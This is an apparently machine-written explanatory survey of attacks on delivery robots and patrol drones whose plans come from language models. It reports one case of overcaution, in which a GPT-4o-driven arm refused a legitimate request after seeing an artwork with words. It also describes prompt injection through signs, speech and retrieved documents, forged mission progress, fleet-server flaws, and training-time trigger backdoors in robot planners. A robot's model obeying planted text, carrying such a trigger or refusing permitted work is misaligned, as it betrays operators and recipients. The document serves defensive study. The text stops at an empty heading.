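# Security of delivery robots and patrol drones that follow language instructions: how they can be diverted or stopped, and how to defend them

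## How these robots turn words into movement

Delivery robots carry meals, parcels and medicines along pavements and hospital corridors. Patrol drones fly through or around a site and send back video. Operators control older designs with coordinates, saved routes or button presses. With a language-guided robot, an operator can type or speak a request in ordinary words, and a language model helps decide what the robot does in response.

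These machines work where strangers can put text, speech or false data in front of them, and the language model may act on that material as if the operator had sent it. The result may be a diversion, in which the machine carries out a different mission from the authorised one, such as taking a parcel to the wrong address. It may also be an early termination, in which the machine stops, returns or lands before its mission is complete, such as a drone landing an hour too soon. Either can happen without anyone breaking into a computer or anything crashing. How exposed a machine is depends largely on where the language model sits in it and what the model can change.

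### From a request to a moving machine

An operator might ask a robot to take a package from a desk to Room 101, or a guard might ask a drone to patrol a fenced site for two hours, film each gate and report anyone inside the fence. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) uses the delivery as an example and describes four layers that such a robot typically has: a user interface, a planner, a translator that turns the plan into commands, and a low-level controller.

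*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) maps the data flows of a ground robot that relies on a nearby server and on a language model in another company's data centre. A program on the server, the prompt builder, combines the operator's request with a description of the scene, notes on the work so far and a set of standing rules into a single input for the model.

The planner is the language model that turns this input into a list of steps, often by choosing from a fixed menu of functions. In the experimental study *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026), the menu has 25 functions, including navigating to a place, picking up an object, monitoring a target, waiting and stopping. The planner must answer in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can process. For the package, the steps would be to go to the desk, pick up the package,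 go to Room 101 and put it down. (A robot without an arm waits at the desk until someone loads it.) Two functions matter for security: stopping, which the planner can choose like any other function, and an entry that permits "any other action", which means the menu limits the planner less than it appears to.

The translator then puts each step in concrete terms, such as replacing "Room 101" with a point on the robot's map. The controller, the conventional software that runs the motors, follows the path to that point, slowing for people and steering round obstacles such as trolleys. On a drone, the controller is the autopilot, the firmware that keeps the aircraft stable and flies it to a given coordinate. The controller has no record of why the trip is happening, so its obstacle avoidance works the same way whether the destination is Room 101 or Room 103.

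Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) built a drone version of this chain, described in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*. Their program sends the operator's request to a language model along with descriptions of 98 tools, which cover flight commands, aircraft readings and mission functions. The model responds with a request to use a tool. A server with its own built-in limits checks the request and passes it to the autopilot. The result goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model reports that the mission is complete.

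*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on model-driven robots and defences against them, describes the cycle in general terms. The system starts with the user's task, anything it has remembered or looked up, and current sensor readings. From these it forms a structured picture of the world, reasons internally, makes a plan, and produces an action it can execute. The action changes the robot's state and, through it, the physical world, which supplies the next observation. If the package robot finds a corridor door closed, that becomes a new observation, and the planner looks for another route.

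Much of the model's value comes from replanning. But replanning also lets something the robot encounters on its way change the mission, because the model can choose a new destination room in the same step as a new corridor.

Long missions can fail even without an attacker. Ramos Silva and Burke ran a 37.8-minute mission from a fixed script, without a language model, and it finished despite a four-minute disconnection. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed. They attribute the weakness on multi-step missions more to how the software was arranged than to the size of the models, and they blame some of the failures on their own tools. The mission's starting point, legs and finishing condition were held only in the model's context window (the text it can use at a given moment). Tools that had data on only one leg returned reports worded as if they covered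 the whole mission, and the models acted on those reports. The guard's two-hour patrol is more than three times as long as this mission. If a badly worded status report can mislead a model about a mission's progress, a forged one presumably can too.

### When there is no plan to read

A vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction directly into movement commands. It combines the planner and translator in one network, and Liu and colleagues point out that the world state, the reasoning and the plan may never appear in a form that anyone can inspect. With a separate planner, a program or a person can compare the step "go to Room 103" with an order for Room 101 before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model may provide only a stream of small movements to check, none of which looks wrong on its own, so the mistake becomes apparent only when the robot passes the right door.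 A monitor can still compare the robot's position with the area its mission allows, but that check comes later and gives less warning.

A readable plan helps a checker only if the checker also has the original order, because a step such as "Go to Room 103" could be correct for a different package.

Some designs fall between the two. In *A Study on Prompt Injection Attack Against LLM-Integrated Mobile Robotic Systems*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to drive a simulated robot towards a red can. In each cycle the model received the operator's text, a camera picture, the result of the last command and an image made from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It returned control signals with a written justification. A separate program compared the proposed travel distance with the free space the lidar had measured, and if the move was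 unsafe it prompted the model again, up to three times. This safety check tests only whether a move is physically acceptable, so a safe move towards the wrong object would pass.

Research on drones has mostly favoured language models whose answers another program interprets. Ramos Silva and Burke surveyed 22 earlier systems and found that twelve call the model once per instruction, while eight run a loop in which the model answers repeatedly with text or tool requests. A model that plans the whole patrol before take-off and is not called again is less exposed, because it cannot react to a sign the drone films an hour later, but it also cannot help if the drone meets a blocked gate.

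### What the planner reads

Conventional robots work from structured goals, sensor streams and fixed connections to other programs. A model-driven robot may read much more, and Liu and colleagues point out that text that was once only content can influence the robot's physical actions once it enters the control loop. The table lists the inputs, with an example from each mission.

| Input | Package for Room 101 | Two-hour patrol |
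|---|---|---|
| Operator text | The request and any later correction | Site, duration, what to report |
| Speech transcripts | Words from people near the robot, turned into text | A guard's spoken orders |
| Scene text (words the camera can see) | Door numbers, notices, parcel labels, screens | Signs on gates, lettering on vehicles |
| Maps | Rooms, lifts, closed areas | Fence line, patrol points, no-fly areas |
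| Memory | Steps already done, doors found locked | Laps completed, earlier alerts |
| Retrieved documents | Building directory, delivery notes | Site rules, weather and airspace notices |
| Sensor summaries | Position, battery, obstacle ahead | Position, battery, wind, flight mode |
| Other robots' messages | A lift is occupied | A second drone has taken the north side |

The model also receives the maker's standing instructions and its own earlier output, such as the previous command in Zhang and colleagues' robot. Few machines use every kind of input. For example, a drone with no microphone has no speech transcripts, and a robot that delivers using a fixed map may never retrieve a document.

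Retrieved documents are harder to track than the table suggests. Nagaraja and colleagues distinguish two ways outside material can reach the model. The operator's server may fetch it, in which case the server can inspect it first. Or the company that hosts the language model may look it up while the model is composing an answer, in which case the operator's server receives a plan already influenced by a page that never passed through it.

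Each such passage is a trust boundary, a point where information moves from a less trusted source into a part of the system that acts on it. Nagaraja and colleagues count six places where data cross into or out of the protected parts of their robot and its server: the links with the operator, the hosted model, an external camera, outside services, the robot's radio connection and the physical surroundings. The surroundings are easy to overlook, but a notice on a wall is also a source of data.

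The prompt builder may combine all this material into one prompt before the model produces a plan. Labels can identify the source of each part. In *Semantic Denial of Service*, for example, the planner receives speech in an audio log, where a tag can mark a speaker as unknown or as a verified operator. But the tag is also text that the model must interpret, and it can't force the model to ignore an unknown speaker.

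### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is when someone with no authority over a machine places an instruction in material its model reads, so that the model follows it. The problem first became familiar in chatbots and assistants that read web pages, where an injected instruction could replace the user's goal with the attacker's.

In direct injection, the attacker addresses the model as a user would, for example by getting hold of the delivery robot's operator screen and typing in a new destination. Zhang and colleagues used direct injection in their experiment, sending every malicious instruction through the channel meant for the human operator.

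In indirect injection, the attacker puts an instruction in something the robot will read while working, such as a notice beside a door, a delivery note, or a message from another machine. A patrol drone might read one on a sign or in a document it consults about the site. Because the attacker never addresses the model as a user, they need no account or password, and they may be far away by the time the robot arrives.

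Direct and indirect injection are harder to tell apart when the instructions are spoken. If a passer-by orders a robot built for conversation to go elsewhere, that would be direct injection, because the passer-by is addressing the robot as a user, though an unauthorised one. The same words would be indirect injection if they came from a loudspeaker across the street and the robot picked them up in a background transcript. The defence may well be the same in both cases, since neither source is authorised to change the mission.

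An attack on the sensor gives the robot false data about the world, for example by dazzling a camera or altering the picture so that a wall looks like open floor. In an indirect injection through scene text, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the camera and the text recognition by contrast work correctly. They read words that are really there, and the robot wrongly treats those words as a command. A better camera would only make the words easier to read.

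Some printed notices are true and useful, so a robot that ignored them all would miss information it needs. Chepuri and Srivastava imagine a hospital robot that finds a notice redirecting deliveries to another station, which could be genuine, malicious or out of date. A robot can reasonably change its path because of a sign that a corridor is wet, but changing the recipient requires mission authority, the right to set or change a mission's destination, object, area, duration or permitted tools. The hospital's operator holds that right, so a printed notice cannot authorize a change of recipient, even when the notice is correct.

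### Which machines in service use a language model

The robots described so far are laboratory systems. The robots that companies have put on pavements or sold for patrols look more conventional, at least in published accounts.

Serve Robotics, a San Francisco company, is the best documented of the pavement operators. It had deployed more than 2,000 robots in the United States by December 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Serve Robotics has deployed 2,000+ delivery robots across the U.S* (2025). *How Serve Robotics Achieved 99.8% Success for Last-Mile Autonomous Delivery*, a customer story from its chip supplier, NVIDIA, describes detailed maps and an established driving system, to which Serve was adding foundation models after buying Vayu Robotics. Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, and they do not necessarily process language.

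Serve announced its own driving model in late 2026. Until then, according to Reuters' *Serve Robotics lance un modèle d'IA pour des robots plus rapides*, the robots had used hand-coded navigation logic, and remote supervisors stepped in at difficult obstacles. The new model uses lidar and cameras to interpret the behaviour of people nearby and adjust the robot's path. Serve claims that it reduces human interventions by a third and makes the robots over 50% faster in crowded places. Serve built it from a mixture of open-source and proprietary models, and it is not publicly known whether any of them responds to written words. Nothing published shows that the driving model takes instructions in words or can change the delivery address.

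Serve opened its delivery robot fleet to outside developers in late 2026. According to DonanımHaber's *Teslimat uygulamalarının komisyonlarına robotlu çözüm*, a Turkish report on the launch, developers supply only the start and destination coordinates. Serve's systems handle routing, obstacles and remote supervision, and its staff manually approve types of delivery. Because the destination is a set of coordinates, there is no sentence for a language model to reinterpret along the way. However, AI agents can also use the developer portal. A prompt injection in a misleading email could cause an agent's language model to order a delivery to the wrong place, and the robot would carry out the order exactly as received.

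Talking to the public is another separate function. Serve Robotics (2026) announced in April that it had demonstrated "Maggie", a conversational robot that responds to people in real time over a mobile network. The announcement does not suggest that a passer-by's words can alter a route. A buyer would need to find out whether the model that holds the conversation can also call any function that moves the robot. Checking for a large model on board will not settle this, because the model could run remotely. Korosec, in *Serve Robotics launches new business to become the AWS for robots*, reports that Serve now sells a service connecting robots in the field to AI systems in data centres.

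Serve is one operator among several, and its design is no evidence about the fleets of its competitors.

Amazon's Ring announced two patrol machines in late 2026, a $250 indoor drone and a $1,000 wheeled rover for businesses. Their "AI Pilot" software combines cameras, specialised vision models, other sensors and cloud processing, according to Cybernews' *Amazon’s Ring debuts $250 security drone to patrol your home*. The drone flies on a schedule, at the owner's request or when an alarm goes off, and the software plans its route on a saved map. Boston 25 News' *‘New era of security’* (2026) adds that the software creates the map and suggests patrol routes. Neither article says that a language model helps choose the route. The drone flies for up to eight minutes and then charges for about an hour, so it could be in the air for only about sixteen minutes of the guard's two-hour patrol.

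Drones that answer emergency calls can also receive their destination as data. BriefGlance's *Skydio's Drone System Hits 10M Calls, Reshaping 911 Response* describes call-logging software that passes incident details to the flight program of Skydio, a drone maker, so a drone can leave for the address without anyone retyping it. This transfer between two programs doesn't show whether the product uses a language model elsewhere. A false emergency report could still send the drone to the wrong place.

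Language models have directed robots' movement in demonstrations. Scout AI (2026), a defence company, showed its Fury system turning a commander's stated objective into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. The demonstration used real hardware, but the account is the company's own and the setting was military. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has applied language models to an earlier stage, planning flight paths, where a trained expert currently makes every decision. A model used only for this planning would finish before the drone took off.

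Any developer can get the parts for a language-guided patrol. Google's *Robotics with streaming*, the documentation for a robotics model in preview, proposes robots that watch a scene and act when a specified event occurs, and groups of robots that share the state of a task in one session. Few researchers have tested such systems outdoors, or even outside a simulator. Ramos Silva and Burke counted 59 pairings of a project with a family of language models across the 22 earlier drone projects, and only nine involved a real aircraft. They have since used their own server to fly physical quadcopters with six different language models. Attack figures for language-guided drones therefore can't be taken as rates for the aircraft now on sale.

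## Who could attack, and with what access

How much a weakness in a delivery robot or patrol drone matters depends on who could use it. A threat model describes the attacker that a defence has to withstand. It must state the attacker's goal, access (what they can touch or send data to), knowledge of the machine, and limits (what they can't or won't do). For example, a sign that diverts a robot nine times out of ten is a serious problem if any pedestrian could put it up, but a smaller one if it works only for someone who has spent a week studying a copy of the robot's model.

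Liu and colleagues sort attackers by access. A black-box attacker can only talk to the system, alter its surroundings or observe its output. A grey-box attacker also knows part of the design, such as the functions the planner can choose from. A white-box attacker has the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set during training). A system-level attacker can reach the network, the passwords or the messages between robots. Physical closeness is separate from these categories but can also matter, because a printed notice works only where the camera can read it.

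### Six possible attackers

The table applies the four parts to people and companies that might interfere with the package for Room 101 or the two-hour patrol.

| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Amusement, or anger at robots | Camera and microphone range, the robot's body | Usually none | A few minutes, no account |
| Cargo thief | The contents | The same, at a spot of their choosing | The usual route | Must leave before help arrives |
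| Intruder | A gap in the patrol | Outside the fence, within radio range | Patrol times, from watching | Must not raise an alarm |
| Dishonest customer | Free goods, a refund, someone else's order | A real account and its order notes | How orders and refunds work | The operator has their details |
| Insider | Theft, sabotage, a bribe | Operator's screen, maps, site documents | How staff set missions | Colleagues and logs may expose them |
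| Supplier of models or software | Spying or sabotage | The product before the operator receives it | Everything about its own part | May not know where the robot will work |

A thief robbing a delivery robot and an intruder evading a patrol drone may stand in the same spot with the same equipment, but they differ in how noticeable the machine's failure can be. The thief can accept an obvious failure if the parcel is out of the box before anyone arrives. The intruder needs the patrol to end in a way that looks routine, because a guard will come to the fence if the drone crashes or loses its link.

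A dishonest customer has a genuine login, so checking passwords won't stop them. The operator also has to check whether the customer is authorized to make each request, such as changing the destination of someone else's order.

An insider who is authorized to set missions doesn't need prompt injection, because they can type "Room 103" as the destination. Prompt injection could still help them hide, since an instruction left in a site document might change later missions without their name appearing on any of them.

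A supplier may also do harm without meaning to, if someone has tampered with its product.

Few of these people have a reason to cause disruption for its own sake. McKeon notes in *JekyllBot:5 Vulnerabilities Impact Mobile Robot Used in Healthcare* that most attackers want money and have no incentive to disrupt a hospital. That makes theft and refund fraud more plausible than sabotage, though attackers can also cause disruption and demand a ransom to end it.

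### What a public place changes

Anyone on a pavement can stand in front of a robot's camera, talk near its microphone or tape a notice to a wall on its route, whereas a factory can fence off its robots and decide who comes near them. Staff are often not nearby, so an attacker can try several times without anyone seeing the failed attempts.

The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who set a delivery robot upright after finding it face down on the pavement, then three hours later saw a pedestrian kicking the same robot on another corner. Within the previous year, a man in Miami had tried to throw a robot off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento had filmed themselves toppling and slamming one in a video that drew nearly 2.5 million views. Wording that diverted or stopped a robot could spread in the same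 way, and copying it would take less effort than a physical attack.

A hospital corridor is less exposed, but patients, visitors and contractors all walk through it.

Public places also contain people with real authority that a robot can't recognise. In Arizona, armed police told a delivery robot to leave the area around a house, according to Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona*. It stayed until the operation was over, and the officers had to change their plan for entering the house. The robot's owners said it had stopped and waited safely, as intended. Nothing in the account suggests that it could understand speech. A robot that could would also need a way to tell a police officer from anyone else shouting the same words.

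### Where an attack first gets in

Liu and colleagues classify each attack by the first trust boundary it crosses, meaning the first point where the attacker directly corrupts something the system relies on. They do this because an attacker can use the same technique, such as prompt injection, through the operator's screen, a sign, a stored document or another robot, and those routes need different defences. Classifying attacks by the final wrong movement would not separate them either, since almost every attack on a robot ends in one.

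Their full description of an attack has four parts: the entry, the mechanism (how the attacker carries out the attack), the path through the rest of the system, and the effect. The two running examples could look like this.

| | Package for Room 101 | Two-hour patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Physical surroundings: a notice that the camera reads correctly | World state: a false record that every lap is complete |
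| Mechanism | Indirect prompt injection | Forged mission status |
| Path | Scene description, plan, new point on the map, controller | Planner's input, decision that the work is done, return command, autopilot |
| Effect | The package arrives at Room 103 | The drone lands after an hour and the gates go unwatched |

In the patrol example, the planner follows the guard's instructions but relies on a false record of its progress. The attacker issues no command, so a filter that looks for malicious commands finds none. Liu and colleagues therefore separate the integrity of facts from the integrity of instructions. The remedy here is to protect the progress record, perhaps by comparing it with the positions that the autopilot logged.

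The entry point depends on which boundary the attacker crosses first. If the attacker forged the record by breaking into the radio link, the entry point would be the network, and the false status would be a later step in the attack. If someone planted a fault in the model during training, the entry point is the supply chain, even when a spoken word triggers the fault months later.

The survey covers 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences, collected up to 15 August 2026. Thirty of the attack records date from 2026. Liu and colleagues assign each record to one or more of twelve parts of the system.

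| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Models, training data and suppliers | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context, memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| Physical surroundings, such as signs and screens | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state and the robot's position | 4 | 8 |
| The model's internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
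| Goals and plans | 17 | 22 |
| Commands, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution and availability | 5 | 18 |

Three quarters of the defences involve the commands that turn a decision into movement. Liu and colleagues consider this a sensible last barrier, but a check there may still let a robot drive safely to the wrong room. It can also miss a false memory or a forged report from another robot. Researchers have studied memory, networks and messages between robots the least.

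Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers measure academic attention, not the probability of an attack. Researchers write many papers on cameras and commands partly because tests of them are easy to score. Network studies are scarce in the survey partly because it excludes most conventional robot security research; only five of the 58 attack records come from that field. Yet the best-documented ways to take over a working delivery robot exploit flaws in networked fleet software.

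### Following the data through one robot

Nagaraja and colleagues examine one design, the ground robot with a nearby server and a hosted language model, and ask what could go wrong wherever data cross a boundary. They use STRIDE, a standard software security checklist with six categories of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying responsibility afterwards), disclosing information, denying service and gaining extra privileges.

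The attackers considered in the analysis can sit on the same network, run an outside service, control what a camera sees, use the operator's interface or fit hardware inside the robot. The analysis also treats the hosted model as untrusted. These capabilities can be combined, but no attacker starts with privileged access to the computers. The analysis leaves out tampering with the model before delivery, physical destruction and groups of robots, so it doesn't cover suppliers or vandals, and it covers insiders only in part.

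Conventional hacking, attacks on sensors and attacks through language can use the same connections between parts of the system. For instance, an attacker might alter a command on the radio link between server and robot, or replay an old one that is no longer safe. The same link carries camera data back to the server, including any instruction written on a sign. Authenticating the traffic would help against altered and replayed commands, but not against instructions on signs.

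Nagaraja and colleagues then trace three complete attacks. One starts at the operator's screen with a malicious instruction designed to keep the model from refusing. Nothing between that screen and the robot independently checks whether the resulting plan is acceptable, so safety depends on the model refusing.

In another attack, the attacker puts a written sign in view of a camera fixed to the building. The server describes the scene in words for the planner, which may then treat the sign's text as an instruction, even if the robot never passes the sign. In the last attack, the hosted model reads a forged site rule through its own look-ups. These bypass the server, so the operator would have no record that the model had read the rule.

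An attack can also continue to affect the robot or drone after the attacker leaves. If the server stores the false text in its memory, the prompt builder may retrieve it in later planning cycles. A false notice that a gate is closed could then shorten the next patrol, even if someone had already taken the notice down.

The analysis also finds that no component in this design keeps tamper-evident logs. After the package had gone to Room 103, the operator could not tell whether the customer's order, the model's plan, a sign or an altered message was responsible. That helps an insider who wants to avoid blame and a customer who falsely claims that nothing arrived.

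For drones, Nagaraja and colleagues expect hardware tampering to be harder, but the radio link has to reach further and false satellite signals become a proportionally larger concern. Running the language model on the machine would remove the network link to the model but put all the processing on one small computer. They tested none of this on a physical robot. They use other researchers' experiments to show that their three attacks are plausible, and they give no success rates.

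### Attacks that need no language

The simplest way to attack a delivery robot is to pick it up, force the lid or stand in its way, which works on any robot that stops for pedestrians. Jacobs writes in *The rise of delivery robots is sparking vandalism, protests, and debate* that some of the interference in online clips looks like attempted theft and some like frustration. The attacker needs no knowledge of the robot's software, but has to be there in person, usually in view of its cameras, and stops only the robot in front of them.

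An attacker can stop a whole fleet without reaching a model, by making a threat that the people running the fleet can hardly ignore. According to VentureBeat's *Bomb hoax leads Starship to temporarily suspend food delivery robots*, a student at Oregon State University claimed on social media to have hidden bombs in the robots that Starship Technologies ran on the campus. The company suspended the service there, and the university community received an alert to avoid all robots. The student later called it a prank.

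Satellite-navigation spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit signals so that a receiver calculates the wrong position. The drone can then end up in the wrong place even if its planner chose the right gate and its autopilot steers correctly. A rule that keeps it inside the fence could also fail if it relies on the same false position. The package robot is less exposed because it finds its way indoors with a map and its own sensors. Nagaraja and colleagues list spoofing among the threats to a robot's ability to locate itself, but they don't estimate how often it happens. They add that a machine with no fail-safe may continue its last action if an attacker jams its control link.

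Flaws in fleet software reach furthest, because one server may control every robot in a building or every robot that a company has sold.

The Aethon TUG is a wheeled robot that carries medicines and supplies in hundreds of hospitals. Cynerio's *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes five flaws in the server that controls it. The flaws could let someone without a login drive the robots, cancel their tasks, and open the drawers that hold medication. The robots could also call lifts and enter restricted areas, so an attacker could send one through doors they couldn't open themselves.

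Cynerio, a hospital security company, found the problem while working at a hospital whose robots were not online. It then found several other hospitals whose robots were connected to the internet, and it could control the robots at each one from its own laboratory. Its researchers say they did not carry out most of the harmful actions they saw were possible.

Cynerio sells protection against flaws of this kind, so independent confirmation matters. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists the same five flaws and confirms that they could give an attacker full control of robot functions. It rates the worst flaw 9.8 out of 10. HC3's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server* (2022), an alert from the US health department, passed the warning on to hospitals. Aethon fixed the flaws in software version 24 and checked the firewalls at its customers'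 sites. CISA knew of no public exploit for the flaws.

Pudu Robotics makes delivery robots for restaurants, offices and hospitals. In August 2025 a researcher found that the company's servers checked whether a caller had a valid login but not whether the robot belonged to that caller. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) explains that anyone with a login could send any robot anywhere, cancel its tasks or change its settings. Red Hot Cyber reports that a trial account for prospective buyers was enough. A customer could have redirected another table's food to their own, or diverted deliveries in restaurants they had never visited.

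The evidence is weaker than for Aethon because it comes mainly from the researcher's own account. The researcher quotes a reply in which Pudu accepted the report and promised a patch, and says the fix followed two days later. The researcher's examples of diverted medicines and stolen office documents are hypothetical.

The post originally said that Pudu had ignored several weeks of messages, but a correction at the end, dated 3 September 2025, withdrew this. Pudu had not received the first emails to its sales and support addresses, and it began work on a fix once it saw the report. Red Hot Cyber's article still says that the researcher got no response.

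Other makers have made similar mistakes. IOActive (2026), a security company, took over one robot lawnmower, found that the whole fleet used the same built-in credentials, and confirmed that it could command any of 267 connected machines. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* covers a flaw in the drone maker DJI's servers. The Edge Singapore reports that flaws in several walking robots from the Chinese maker Unitree could give an attacker within radio range broad control.

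Haste may be one reason some robots are exposed to attack. A robotics engineer quoted in Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* says Unitree has often shipped its four-legged robots with developers' remote access still enabled, while makers of finished products such as cars usually switch it off. This does not prove that any particular delivery fleet is open to remote access today.

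At Aethon and Pudu, the false order would have reached the robot as an ordinary command from its own server, so neither a more careful language model nor a filter for suspicious sentences would have helped.

### When the fault arrives with the product

A supplier can leave a backdoor in a robot before the operator first switches it on. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) describes one in the Unitree Go1, a robot dog. Anyone who found a public web service could see where the dogs were and, if a dog was online, watch its camera without logging in. They could also control the dog if its owner had not changed the default password. The location and live video alone would help an intruder, because they show where a patrol is not looking.

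An inspector can find such a backdoor by examining the robot's network connections, but a fault hidden in a model's training is harder to see. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted such a fault in planners for household robots. Their attacker has no access to the robot or to the large language model on the central server, and only supplies the data or the service that adapts the model to the robot's job.

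The operator adapts the planner by soft-prompt tuning, which leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small set of numbers that accompanies every request and steers the answer. Here the set was 64 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which a model processes text). The training data came from 5,000 examples of household tasks. In most of the experiments, the researchers added a trigger word to a tenth of the data and paired it with a harmful plan. Training then reduced the planner's departures from the correct plan on ordinary requests, plus its departures from the attacker's plan on requests containing the trigger. The resulting planner behaves well on requests without the trigger word.

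The researchers tried this on seven open models, the largest with about eight billion parameters. With a trigger in the request, the planner produced all the harmful steps in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, it gave safe plans in at least 99.4% of cases. They also planted up to twenty triggers at once, and each worked on its own more than 97% of the time.

When the researchers chose many triggers by the usual rules of thumb, unrelated words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of trials, which an owner would soon notice. Their own method of choosing triggers cut this to 2.5% or less.

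Liu and colleagues also ran six ordinary tasks in a household simulator to see whether the planted fault damaged normal work. For one model, Llama-2-7B, the average success rate was 68.8% with clean training and 70.7% with the fault, so the fault looks harmless on average. Success rates on individual tasks changed much more. Working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. A buyer with a clean copy might notice such differences, but would have little reason to use the altered one. Liu and colleagues conclude that good performance on ordinary tasks can't establish that a model is trustworthy. They recommend checking where the training data came from and whether anyone has altered the add-on files.

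The success rates measure how often attacks produced harmful plans. Only one laboratory demonstration, which used a wheeled robot arm, a toy knife and a toy hand, carried a plan through to movement. Nobody tested a delivery or a patrol. A planted fault could presumably produce a normal-looking plan for a delivery to a different room, which would be less conspicuous than an attack with a knife.

The trigger also has to reach the planner, so the supplier needs help from someone who can put text into a request. A customer filling in an order form might be able to do this. Popular Science, which covered the study's presentation at a 2026 robotics conference, reports that the same university team has built a plan checker called PROTEA.

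Al Nahian and colleagues left the large model unchanged, so an operator who buys a well-tested model from a reputable company could still get a compromised planner if a smaller contractor did the tuning.

### Whether language attacks add anything

The harm on public record comes from kicks, attempted theft and a hoax. Researchers have also found fleet flaws that would have given an attacker control of more robots than any sign could. This gives some support to the objection that someone who can steal, block or hack a robot has no need to mislead its language model.

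There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using words to divert or stop a language-guided delivery robot or patrol drone in service. The closest reported incidents don't qualify. A 2024 video appeared to show a small robot called Erbai persuading twelve larger ones to leave a Shanghai showroom, but The Edge Singapore describes the episode as a planned test. The spoken order in Arizona had no effect, and the bomb hoax worked by deceiving people.

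However, the lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. Few machines now in service are known to let a language model set or change a mission, so attackers have had few targets. Where a robot keeps no reliable record of what its planner read, operators could mistake a successful injection for an ordinary error.

The objection is stronger for some attackers than for others. A cargo thief at the kerb gains little from attacking through language, because lifting the lid is quicker. An insider with the right to set missions gains little except concealment. An intruder has more to gain, because jamming a drone or knocking it down draws attention to the fence, while a patrol that ends with a normal landing and a report of "mission complete" may not. A dishonest customer also has more to gain, because a parcel that reaches the wrong room by an apparently valid plan looks like the company's error.

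Language attacks can also require less access than hacking. CHAI, an attack that uses printed signs, needs no access to the target's software, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*. The weakness behind these attacks may also be harder to fix. Pudu could correct a missing permission check on its servers, but an operator can't make a robot ignore all writing if it has to read door numbers.

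These advantages matter little unless the planner can change the mission. The objection is right where an ordering system fixes the destination and the model only talks to pedestrians, because an injected instruction can't redirect the robot. The objection weakens as operators let the planner choose rooms, patrol areas and finishing times. An operator whose fleet server accepts orders from any account should still fix that first, because the flaw exposes every robot at once and the fix is well understood. However, fixing the server won't protect a robot whose planner treats a stranger's notice as a new order.

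## When a robot takes a sign for an order

On its way to Room 101, the package robot passes door numbers, fire notices, posters, a whiteboard and the labels on other people's parcels, and its camera captures them all equally well. Some of this text should affect what the robot does, but hardly any of it comes from someone with the right to change its mission.

### Informing, misleading and commanding

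Text in front of a robot can inform it, mislead it or command it.

| | Package for Room 101 | Two-hour patrol | What the robot has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | "Corridor closed" at a closed corridor | "Gate 4" on Gate 4 | Whether the statement is true |
| Mislead | "Corridor closed" at an open corridor | "Gate 4" on Gate 3 | Whether the statement is true |
| Command | An instruction to leave parcels at another room | An instruction to land | Whether the author has authority |

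A false notice can have exactly the same wording as a true one, so the robot has to check the statement against something else, such as its lidar or the operator's map. This check doesn't work for commands, because they are neither true nor false. For a command, the robot has to consider who gave it and what that person is allowed to change. Liu and colleagues call this "semantic authority". A filter that looks for malicious wording would miss some unauthorized commands because, as they point out, a harmless sentence may still lack the authority to override the operator's goal.

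A robot can't reliably tell which kind of sign it has encountered from the sign's grammar. A road worker's "Stop" board is a command, and the robot should obey it for as long as the worker holds it up. "Room 101 has moved to the second floor" is a statement, but a robot that treats it as true will deliver to a different door.

A robot should neither obey every sign nor ignore them all. Suppose a cleaner closes the corridor to Room 101 and tapes up a notice sending traffic through the next wing, without telling whoever runs the robots. A robot that ignores signs would drive onto the wet floor. One that obeys them would take the detour, but it would also follow a notice that a thief had taped up to lead it past an unwatched exit. Keeping the destination fixed and limiting detours to approved corridors reduces what the thief can gain but doesn't eliminate it.

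The notice about the moved room is harder to handle, because it may be true and acting on it changes where the package ends up. The robot should probably stop and ask the operator. A drone that films a notice closing the airspace beyond a gate should probably do the same, because it may hit something if it flies on and will leave the gate unwatched if it turns back. But stopping to ask lets anyone who can write a sign make the robot wait.

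Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call the problem trust boundary confusion. They give the example of a car that sees the same instruction to turn in three places. One sign directs it round a roadblock, another belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the trip, and an attacker put up the third to send the car off a cliff. They argue that earlier research mostly assumed a model should reject all such text, so they tested both helpful and misleading text.

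In one of the researchers' demonstrations, a small robot arm run by GPT-4o made both kinds of error. A user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, unaware of a handwritten warning about wet paint, and the model planned the move despite the warning. When the researchers instead placed an artwork containing a few words nearby, the model raised a safety alert and refused a legitimate request. These single cases don't show how often either error happens, but the second shows that text can stop a robot even when nobody intends it to.

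Chang and colleagues also tested a filter that removes all the text it finds in a picture before the model plans. They used an image-editing program, where the helpful text was a notice such as a copyright warning. The filter stopped every misleading instruction, but it also removed every helpful notice, so the program never acted on a genuine warning.

### What CHAI tested

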